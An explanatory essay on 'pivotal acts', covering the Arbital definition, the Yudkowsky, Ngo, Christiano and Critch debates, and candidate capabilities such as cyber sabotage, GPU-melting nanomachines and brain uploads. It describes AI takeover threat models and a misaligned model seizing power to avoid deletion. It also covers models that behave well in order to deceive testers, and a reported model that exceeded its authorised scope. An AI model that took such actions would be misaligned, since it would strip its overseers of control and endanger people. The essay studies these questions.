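# Pivotal acts: what it would mean for one AI developer to be able to solve hard problems on demand

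## What is a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. People nearly always use the term for an action taken with the help of very capable AI, and their standard example is one AI company stopping all the others from building a dangerous system. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how advanced AI could go wrong.

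Suppose a company trains a new model and its staff find in early testing that it can break into nearly any computer network and stay there unnoticed, which no rival's model can do. The staff expect two or three competitors to have an equally strong model within the year, and they think at least one of them will be careless with it. The company could go to its government, publish a warning, or keep the discovery to itself. It could also use the model now to disable the competitors' projects. If it did that, and the danger went away as a result, the company would have carried out a pivotal act.

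A developer here is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Exactly what counts as AGI is disputed, but the case above does not depend on it, since a model can be dangerous in one respect and mediocre in others.

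An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend and nothing harmful besides. The alignment problem is that nobody knows how to guarantee this for systems much more capable than people. In the invented case, the company wants to act because a careless competitor might build a misaligned system. But the company's own model might be misaligned too, and if ordered to disable the competitors, it could do something nobody intended. The explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes the hope that an AI that can take one limited action might be easier to align than one that has to be trustworthy in everything, and that the action would give people time to solve the rest of the problem.

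### The Arbital definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. The current version of Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This long horizon excludes almost everything that people ordinarily count as important, including curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Candidates that might pass include an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences (AI systems far beyond human ability) from arising, and a way of enhancing human intelligence so much that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive without it.

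Yudkowsky also "guarded" the term, meaning that he asked people not to stretch it. He had in mind cases where someone proposes X as vital to humanity's survival, the case for X turns out weaker than it looked, and the proposer then finds some chain of causes by which X is still "relevant". In his example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity starts to offer grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write a manageable paper about self-driving vehicles and unemployment among truck drivers. The paper seems to qualify because unemployment could slow economic growth, slow growth could make countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Yudkowsky argues that each link in this chain is only one of many influences on the next, so the paper would have almost no effect on the final result. For the same reason, he rejects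 an AI that only certifies mathematical theorems.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a deck of cards. The deck's few aces represent superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they end in catastrophe. The many other cards represent the chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants that developers produce along the way. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card stops the dealing, and it makes no difference how many ordinary cards come first. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. According to Arbital, a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, while one that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Yudkowsky sets no threshold between one percentage point and eighty, and some of the later dispute over the term is about that gap.

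The deck may also contain a joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing. Yudkowsky considers this card hugely significant but not necessarily good, presumably because it would block the red aces as well as the black ones. The joker is the card closest to the popular picture of a pivotal act, in which someone shuts down AI development.

In Yudkowsky's other main example, an AI can build molecular machinery, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in any detail. On instruction, it designs a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times human speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The researchers still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. But they are no longer in an equal-speed race with everyone else, and they have practically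 unlimited time to check their work. Yudkowsky counts the upload as pivotal, even though it shuts nothing down, because it improves the odds so much. It passes the test that the truck-driver paper failed, because no other uploads would exist.

### How the meaning has moved

The 2015 version used "pivotal" for disasters as well as rescues, so a hostile AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so a question such as "how hard is the easiest pivotal event?" had two very different answers. In November 2021 the page was revised, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that "pivotal act" meant only a good event, "existential catastrophe" meant a bad one, and "astronomically significant event" covered both. This revision also added the word "positive" to the definition.

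The term was spreading at about the same time. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, recalls that he first heard it in 2020, and heard it much more often after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. He suspected that most people had picked it up from context and never read the page. He complained that they used it for anything that would "delay AGI for a few years or decades".

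A commenter under the post answered that a delay can qualify as a pivotal act if there is a plan for using the time. If some project would secure a good future given six more years, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a project, the delay has to last as long as the work turns out to need. Another participant had raised this with people in person and said they hadn't known a plan was required. That complaint is more useful than the one about vocabulary, because a delay without a plan leaves the same danger in place when it ends.

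The term's meaning has changed in other ways too. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, says many people hear it as a dystopian scheme to take over the world with AGI. *What are "pivotal acts"?* points out that in typical use a human attack on a single AI lab might count, although Yudkowsky meant an act that involves powerful AI.

Some critics would prefer to drop the term. One of them argued under Raemon's post that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones, when engineers make something like a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of defence. The same thought lies behind "pivotal processes", in which many institutions reach the result by separate steps. Another reader gave up on the Arbital page partway through. The page's 2021 revision, which another person wrote with Yudkowsky's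 agreement, describes how "AI alignment researchers" use the term, and this reader was fairly sure that the phrase meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That may be unkind, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2015 page or the revision as the settled usage of a whole field.

From here on, "pivotal act" means an action by which one party ends the danger from rival AI projects, either by disabling them or by making them harmless. This is narrower than the Arbital definition, which includes the fifty researchers solely because they improve the odds. It is also stricter than everyday use. For example, sabotage that sets one laboratory back by a year does not qualify, because the danger returns after that year.

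### Capability, intention, use and outcome

Arguments about pivotal acts often conflate four things: having a capability, intending to use it, using it, and the result. The company in the invented case had the capability as soon as its model could break into the networks, perhaps before anyone on the staff knew. It might never intend to use it. If it did, it might be caught partway through the attempt, or it might disable its competitors but a government might restart their work elsewhere.

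A real and much smaller case shows how different a capability, its use and its outcome can be. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to stronger encryption. Leading AI companies had privately alerted the government to previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (2026). So some developers had a capability, but outsiders cannot judge its size. The article gives no details of the findings, and US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate ..." to the cryptography in use. The companies' only known use of the capability was to tell the government about the weaknesses. The outcome is still open and depends largely on how fast other people replace their systems. The NSA advised agencies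 to isolate and monitor any systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* (2026). Nothing here comes near a pivotal act, but a rival that knew only of the capability would have had to guess what the companies would do with it and what would result.

An action counts as a pivotal act only if it succeeds, both on the Arbital definition and in the narrower sense, in which one party ends the danger from rivals. An action that backfires was never a pivotal act, however carefully it was planned. A developer can therefore only decide to attempt one, without knowing the result, and any argument for doing so should account for the chance of failure from the start.

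A pivotal act is easy to confuse with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose. Such an advantage is a position rather than an action, and its holder may leave it unused or use it for conquest, which need not improve anyone else's prospects. A party might also manage a pivotal act without such an advantage, if it could disable a handful of competing projects but had no hope of ruling the countries they are in.

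A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, whether that is a state, an AI or a treaty body. The term describes how the world is arranged, rather than the act that led to it. States could create a singleton by agreement, without a pivotal act, and Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of astronomical significance. A pivotal act could also leave every existing government in office. The two concepts still overlap, because whoever continues to prevent new AI projects has the final say worldwide on at least that subject.

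### Two kinds of hard problem

The ability to solve hard problems on demand might put a developer in such a position, and it became much less hypothetical in the autumn of 2026. It can mean having an AI that answers open research questions that specialists spend careers on, or having a fast method for computational problems, such as finding the key to an encrypted message.

A recent example of the research sense came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two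 separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Arbital lists this theorem, along with curing cancer, as an example of something without astronomical significance. Yudkowsky reacted to the news by calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", in a post quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The two statements are compatible because knowing that the hypothesis is true gives nobody power over rival projects, but a system able to prove it may be able to do other things that would. How much else it can do is uncertain, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

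The computational sense starts from the difference between finding an answer and checking it. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve but seconds to check. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a computer can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. A general solver would be a method that finds answers to all checkable problems fast enough to be useful. It would break much of modern encryption, since a computer can quickly check whether a guessed key is right.

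A proof that P equals NP would not by itself supply a general solver, as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint from the news site Axios, points out. For example, trying every 128-bit key takes up to 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is infeasible. A method that needed n<sup>3</sup> steps for an n-bit key would finish in about two million steps, but one that needed n<sup>100</sup> steps, which is also polynomial time, would take 2<sup>700</sup>, far more than trying every key.

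An AI that answers research questions may well find that no general solver exists. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Two days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP itself was not far off. Some results point the other way. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in late October both companies said a model of theirs had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard checkable problem, requires a number of steps exponential in its size. A disproof would not by itself provide a usable solver, because a method can beat that limit and still be far too slow.

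A proof of P ≠ NP would not make current encryption safe. It would show that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved in polynomial time, but the problem a particular cipher relies on might not be one of them. Aaronson expects new algorithms to arrive along with the new impossibility proofs, and some of those algorithms to break cryptosystems now in use.

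## Why might one developer have to stop all the others?

The case for a pivotal act depends on the belief that everyone will probably die without one. Otherwise, a developer that disabled its competitors would just be committing sabotage. The argument has four steps:

1. An unaligned AGI could kill everyone.
2. Aligning one system does not stop the next developer from building an unaligned one.
3. Persuasion and regulation will come too late to stop that developer.
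4. So the first developer with a safe AGI must use it to stop all the rest.

Yudkowsky defended nearly all of this in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He had discussed some of it with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in September 2021, in conversations that helped spread the term "pivotal act". His best-known critics accept that unaligned AGI could kill everyone, and some accept that one safe system would not remove the danger. They disagree with him about whether governments could act in time and whether a developer should act alone if governments can't.

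### Could an unaligned AGI kill everyone?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence won't make it kind. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, which gives an unaligned system a reason to get rid of people even if it isn't hostile to them. He also thinks nobody is on course to learn how to give such a system a better goal in time. In his usual example, the system persuades someone to help it make molecular machines, which then kill everybody at once.

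The "safe AGI" in the last step of the argument need not be safe by any ordinary standard. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so a developer could meet his condition and still expose everyone else to an appalling risk.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, objects to the idea that an AI would suddenly kill everyone. It argues that an AI that did this in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, presumably because people run the power stations and chip factories it needs. Yudkowsky's answer in his essay is that a capable enough system would first make itself independent of human infrastructure. That might give people some time to notice, but it doesn't remove the danger.

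Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the essay in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he thinks the molecular machines are unlikely. He expects that before any AI can build them, weaker systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed scientific research. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also predicts earlier and weaker threats. A misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it within months might try to take power while it is still no stronger than humanity, because it would prefer a poor chance of success to certain deletion.

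The argument assumes only that an unaligned AGI could kill everyone, and Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that it could. They disagree about how much warning people would get, which matters more for persuading governments.

### Why would one safe system not be enough?

Suppose a developer builds an AGI and aligns it. Yudkowsky argues that others could still build one, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the problem, because each year weaker organisations could do what only the strongest could do before. He thinks holding back would solve it only if progress in both chips and software stopped completely, everywhere on Earth.

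A developer could also build something too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky compares this to building a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop a careless laboratory six months later. Elsewhere in the essay this interval is as long as three years, and he told Ngo that a very few developers might have AGI to themselves for between three months and two years. He doesn't derive these figures from anything, which is a weakness because the case for acting alone is stronger the shorter the interval is.

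This step also assumes that safe AI would not protect people just by being widely used. Christiano thinks it could, because aligned systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would otherwise need to grow. He doesn't spell out what this includes, but badly secured computers and easy ways to make money online would be natural examples. If aligned systems had already secured the computers and taken the easy money, a later rogue system would find it much harder to get started.

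Whether that is enough depends on how far new technology favours attack over defence. A defender has to protect every network and every laboratory that handles dangerous organisms, while an attacker may need only one that is unprotected. A law-abiding defender also has to get the owners' permission before an attack happens. Some people who reject pivotal acts say this is partly because they don't expect future technology to favour attack so heavily. One of them grants that biotechnology probably favours attack at present, but thinks people can reduce that risk by ordinary means.

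### Will persuasion and regulation come too late?

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published an objection in 2022 that largely accepts the first two steps: AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Critch would only change "the group lets" to "the world lets", and that change contains most of his objection. The argument goes from "somebody has to stop the unsafe projects" to "the first developer has to stop them, by force, with its AGI". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because other people could stop them.

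Critch expects a company to develop other startling abilities on the way to AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they can then help bring in regulation. In the hypothetical case of the model that can break into nearly any network, the company would demonstrate the break-in to officials and leave its competitors' machines alone. Critch also thinks that intending to shut rivals down does harm long before anyone tries it.

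His opponents answered by citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. Governments have seen that such research works and is frightening, and they have plenty of ideas for regulating it, yet the world has not banned it. The opponents argued that AI should be harder to ban, because its worst problems are less visible than a plague and there is far more money in it. One participant replied that the comparison is flawed because states also want to survive, so a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government should alarm them more than a risk to their citizens' health. Another noted that COVID-19 had strained both the American and Chinese governments, so a worse disease would threaten states too.

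The NSA's warning about encryption, which followed private alerts from AI companies, is a small example of what Critch had in mind. It is some evidence against the view that officials never listen. But the NSA was asking people to improve their security, which is much easier than asking developers to give up their most valuable research.

Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments. He doubts there will be a strong consensus about the risk before it is serious. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of meeting such a challenge, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. He still gives governments a much better chance of restricting dangerous AI in time than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving at all.

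The argument depends on how regulation compares with a developer acting alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulation has a 10% chance of arriving in time and a developer acting alone has a 5% chance of success. Regulation will then probably fail, as the third step claims, but the developer should still prefer it. The fourth step follows only if acting alone is the better option. One of Critch's opponents said it was, and put the advantage at several orders of magnitude even after allowing for how other people would react. He gave no calculation, and Critch gave none for the other side.

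A more modest version of the argument doesn't require anyone to plan for a pivotal act. A developer might simply discover that it could disable every rival. It would then have learned that AI is advancing quickly, that others are probably close behind, and that existing rules didn't prevent it from getting this far. According to this version, nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer that happens to have the chance should take it. Critics replied that a sensible developer would have known most of this already. They also noted that disabling the rivals might take only a few flaws in widely used software, which would be little evidence of how close anyone is to AGI. This reply seems right about the company in the invented case, whose model might be excellent at breaking into networks and mediocre at everything else.

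### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act exists

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning ones a developer could carry out with an AI too limited to be dangerous. If an act required only what people can already do, someone could carry it out today, and nobody can. If it requires more, the AI has to find a way to overcome opponents who are roughly as capable as its makers and don't want to be stopped. An AI that can do that can also do terrible harm, so people can no longer rely on its weakness to keep them safe. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its builders design it well and its operators keep it under control.

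His illustration is an AI that burns all GPUs, the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most AI models. He told Ngo that he imagined self-replicating machines, far too small to see, that would spread through the open air and melt only these chips. He thinks aligning an AI to do this would be needlessly hard, because the machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated world without damaging anything else. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unthinkable, and this one lets him show roughly how much power is needed while truthfully saying that he isn't proposing it. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed.

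The example is useful for testing alignment proposals, because Yudkowsky can ask how someone would use their method to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his experience, the proposed system is usually too weak to do that, or the method no longer makes it safe. But it is awkward that he doesn't believe in the best-known example of a pivotal act. He said in 2021 that he had an easier one in mind but didn't name it, so nobody could check whether it was easier. Defenders of pivotal acts have also conceded that melting the GPUs would not count unless something stopped people from making new ones.

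A comment under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) suggests a gentler candidate. An AGI would help make fast-running computer copies of the brains of a developer's best thinkers. Thousands of these copies would watch AI projects around the world and intervene in particular ones before they became dangerous, without destroying chips everywhere. This resembles Arbital's example of fifty uploaded researchers, except that these copies would also police other projects. It might spare a lot of property, but it is hardly a weak act, since the AGI would have to understand the human brain well enough to copy it.

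The argument against weak acts has a gap, because pocket calculators can do things that no person can and they aren't dangerous. To rule out weak acts, Yudkowsky has to show that every ability strong enough to stop the rivals comes with the ability to do terrible harm. He gives two reasons to think it does. The first is that people have looked for an exception and not found one, which is some evidence, though few people have looked. The second is that training a system in one skill also gives it closely related skills. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common.

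In 2021 Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He said he could imagine one that proved theorems far better than people and had no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out. He replied that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, building one would immediately become the obvious thing to work on. He imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, a fairly shallow system that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns might be enough.

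Since then, Claude has helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so this part of the story no longer sounds far-fetched. But Claude is a general-purpose model, not the specialised prover that Ngo described, so its success doesn't show that anyone can separate mathematical skill from other abilities. The story also relies on aliens who reward a proof, and no such aliens exist. A general solver would come closer to stopping rivals, but Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't show whether it could actually stop them.

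### Can a powerful system do one task and nothing else?

If no weak system can perform a pivotal act, the next best option is a strong system confined to one large task. Yudkowsky prefers this because its makers have less to get right. He told Ngo that the first alignment method to work in practice would consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need. The rest would let it think about one dangerous subject without devising a plan that kills its makers.

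Ngo proposed instead that the AI be used to make faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than designing molecular machines, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo answered that solving intellectual problems seemed safer than pursuing results in the world, and that developers might build systems that understood a lot without being strongly inclined to act. He took GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as some evidence for this. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, whatever its makers call it, and that GPT-3 worked mostly from shallow memorised patterns and so was little evidence about deeper minds.

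Christiano agrees with Ngo here. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it can overpower anyone, and he thinks people could check its proposals, because in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 support his view in mathematics, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim that a method will keep a powerful AI honest.

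Recent evidence about confining a system is mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model wasn't built for a single task, so the result doesn't prove that a purpose-built system would fail in the same way. But a developer in a hurry would probably have to use a general model like this one. A developer can usually switch off an ordinary assistant that exceeds its instructions and repair the damage, but would have much less chance to do so with a system permitted to disable every rival in the world.

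On the other hand, OpenAI found the fault before the public release. That fits Christiano's view. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments on systems that aren't yet able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that some faults will appear only in more capable systems, including behaving well to deceive the people running the tests. Christiano thinks researchers can study that kind of deception in advance too. OpenAI's tests don't settle this disagreement, because a model that visibly exceeds its scope isn't hiding anything, at least on that occasion.

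### Does the danger arrive gradually or suddenly?

Much of this dispute is about whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps. *Continuity assumptions* describes a "Discrete World" in which AI systems are either weak and able to perform only weak acts, or strong and able to perform pivotal acts. Methods that keep the weak systems safe usually fail on the strong ones, and there is no warning in between. A person could consistently expect a jump in one respect and smooth progress in another, but in practice people tend to expect jumps everywhere or nowhere. Someone's opinion of pivotal acts may therefore depend heavily on their general sense of how the world changes.

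Smooth progress alone doesn't refute Yudkowsky, however. He believes that an unaligned AI could kill everyone at a lower level of ability than an aligned AI would need to end the danger from rival projects. If he is right, a developer has to work with a potentially lethal system before it can use one to stop the others. If the aligned AI needed less ability, a weak pivotal act would exist. Yudkowsky may be right however smooth progress is, and slow progress could even make things worse, because the world would spend longer between the two levels.

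Christiano's objections suggest that neither level is fixed. If people use aligned systems well below Y to improve their defences, an unaligned AI will need more ability to kill everyone, so X will rise. He also sees nothing in current methods that would force developers to leap from a safe level to a dangerous one, because they can keep training for safety as ability increases. One reader of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual improvement until AI can do research by itself, then a jump to superintelligence. Anyone who hopes to use AI for defence would have to stop at the useful level before the jump, which this reader thinks may be difficult.

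In a discussion of small changes in the comments under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the critic who had compared AI to a nuclear power plant asked for examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years. A commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replied that AGI is new and that its dangers depend on facts about computer science and engineers, so the rarity of heroic rescues in history is no evidence that this case won't need one. The commenter also argued that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately causes a major event.

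The critic called this far too strong. He argued that aligned systems may work better and sell better, which would give developers their own reasons to make AI safer. Many such pressures could change how AI develops without any event that looked important at the time, though he didn't claim they would be enough by themselves. He also complained that MIRI keeps treating matters of degree as binary. In his view, it divides systems into weak and strong, then assumes that the tools for understanding them work on the weak ones and fail on the strong ones.

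Raemon, who wrote the post, took a position between the two. He allowed that safety might not have to come from a single act, but he wanted any set of plans to be enough, together, to end the danger. He suspected that many vague plans would fall short even if people carried out all of them. The same demand applies to pivotal acts, and their defenders have not shown that anyone could carry one out safely.

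Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that most of her group would give a low probability to the world needing such an act, which she described as "a discrete action by a small group of people that flips the gameboard". She was replying to a forum user, Prometheus, in *All of Prometheus's Comments + Replies*. Her group also disliked the idea on moral or practical grounds, but she described the disagreement as mainly factual.

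## Which capabilities could be enough?

People who take pivotal acts seriously have suggested several kinds of AI ability that could make one possible, from breaking into computers to copying human brains. The four tests below come from no published source and serve only to put these proposals in order:

1. Rivals lack the capability and have no defence against it.
2. The developer can turn it into an effect on its rivals, or on the danger they create.
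3. The developer can do this before its rivals catch up.
4. The effect lasts until the danger is over.

Whether a developer acts in time depends on its lead and its conversion time. The lead is how long a rival will take to match the developer's current capability. The conversion time is how long the developer needs to turn a capability into an effect in the world, such as a deployed defence or a disabled rival. A developer with a six-month lead and an eight-month conversion time will be too late, however capable its model is.

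A capability has to pass all four tests, so a proposal that sounds plausible at every step can still be unlikely as a whole. If a capability had an even chance on each test, and the chances were independent, it would pass all four one time in sixteen. The chances aren't independent, because a long lead makes most of the other tests easier.

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) lists four methods that he doesn't want a developer to plan to use: cyber sabotage, physical sabotage, social sabotage and threats. In lectures that he and Wiblin published in 2026, Christiano gave a similar list of advantages that AI systems would have if they tried to take power from people: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. A developer that controlled such systems would have the same advantages, which is one reason a plan to protect people can look so much like a plan to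 take power from them.

### Cyber operations

Critch's list includes cyber sabotage, which means breaking into competitors' computers and destroying their data. A general solver would also be able to break codes. The closest real example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Anthropic's Mythos against a simulated corporate network. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so. But the network had no active defenders, and Mythos failed in another simulation built around industrial equipment. By 30 April the institute had found that another developer's model was about as good, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026).

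Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public and gave it to a group of large American firms through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers found them. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, a programme like this could remove many of the flaws a rogue AI would need to spread. If it helps attackers more, the developer with the best model could hurt its rivals badly.

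Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, argued that attackers have the advantage because they need only one unfixed flaw and large organisations install fixes slowly. When he wrote, in April, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, gives similar reasons. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed fixes at least once a month. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

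That fall is probably smaller than it looks. The average covers only flaws that attackers have already exploited. If the figures group flaws by the date of disclosure, the latest ones leave out flaws that attackers will take longer to exploit, such as one disclosed in 2026 and first exploited two years later.

The evidence on the defenders' side is better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared thirteen firms that had early access to Mythos with other firms, mainly Chinese ones that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

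If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share exploited halves although nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, so increased disclosure may explain much of the fall. The safer conclusion is that publishing the extra flaws didn't help attackers, although there was good reason to worry that it would. Mosk also notes that the data show when a firm issued a fix, but not when its customers installed it.

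Controlled contests provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which AI defenders fixed 54.3% of the flaws and AI attackers got an initial foothold through 28.3%. When the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Things look worse outside the favoured firms. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that nobody has yet fixed, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. It also found the first system that turned newly published fixes into working attacks and launched them with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Both sets of findings can be true. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the balance between attackers and defenders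 depends on whose costs fall faster and who has access to the best models, so rich defenders may gain while everyone else falls behind.

Even if attackers had a clear advantage, cyber sabotage would fall well short of a pivotal act. The developer would have to reach every serious rival, including those that keep their most important machines off the internet, and destroy offline copies of data. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how hard this is. Its makers, probably two states, aimed it at one kind of equipment that they knew in detail, and by the usual estimate it destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges. A rival AI company could also recover by buying new chips, restoring its backups and relying on what its researchers remember. Cyber sabotage would therefore most plausibly fail because its effect wouldn't last unless the developer kept attacking for years.

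The defensive version has a different weakness. Better security doesn't stop a careless company from training a rogue AI on its own machines.

### New physical technology

Yudkowsky's self-replicating machines that melt GPUs are the usual example of physical sabotage. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* explains why he thinks molecular machinery might be enough even if the AI that designed it were mediocre at everything else. Very small machines work very fast, and they build with atoms, which come in a limitless supply of identical copies. Ordinary factories that copied themselves might also be enough, given a long enough lead. However, nanotechnology counts as a pivotal act on Arbital's list only if it gives its operators a direct route to something else on the list, such as preventing hostile superintelligences.

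A developer with such machines could destroy chips in countries where it has no influence, which no cyberattack could reliably do. But the machines would be hard to get. A critic who has built hardware and software estimated that the idea behind a new system is less than 1% of the engineering work, and that the rest is building versions that don't work and finding out why. Before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, so five rounds of ordering, building and testing would take more than a year, even if the AI did all its thinking instantly. That would use up most of the two years that was the longest lead Yudkowsky mentioned to Ngo.

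Some of these delays might not apply to Arbital's route, because it starts with proteins, which laboratories can already make. Predicting protein structures is an early step in that route. AI systems now do this well, but no molecular machinery of this kind has followed, which suggests that most of the difficulty is in the later engineering. Nanotechnology is the candidate most likely to work if a developer had it, but conversion time is the most plausible obstacle to getting it soon enough.

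### Copies of human brains

Whole-brain emulation is the technology behind Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers. The copies would run at 10,000 times human speed, so a six-month lead over a rival would give them 5,000 years to think, and they would hardly need to worry about the lead once they were running.

Everything before that point is slow. Developers would presumably test the scanner on simpler animals before they trusted it with a person, and these tests would take time however capable the AI was. The scan is also dangerous. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes one in which a scan is detailed enough to reveal how the brain's main algorithms work, and someone quickly builds an unaligned AI on the same principles. The developer would therefore have to keep the results secret. Enhancing human intelligence, another of Arbital's candidates, would probably need long medical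 trials, and the enhanced people would still think at human speed.

Even if the copies solve the alignment problem, their solution helps only if other developers use it, and a careless competitor might ignore it if it made training slower or more expensive. To end the danger from rivals, the copies would have to offer a method that added so little time and expense to training that everyone adopted it, or find some way to supervise the other projects.

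### Mass persuasion

Critch uses "social sabotage" to mean using AI to produce mass media campaigns that get governments to shut competitors down by legal means. If the campaigns succeeded, the police and the courts would enforce the shutdown, so the developer would need no new weapon.

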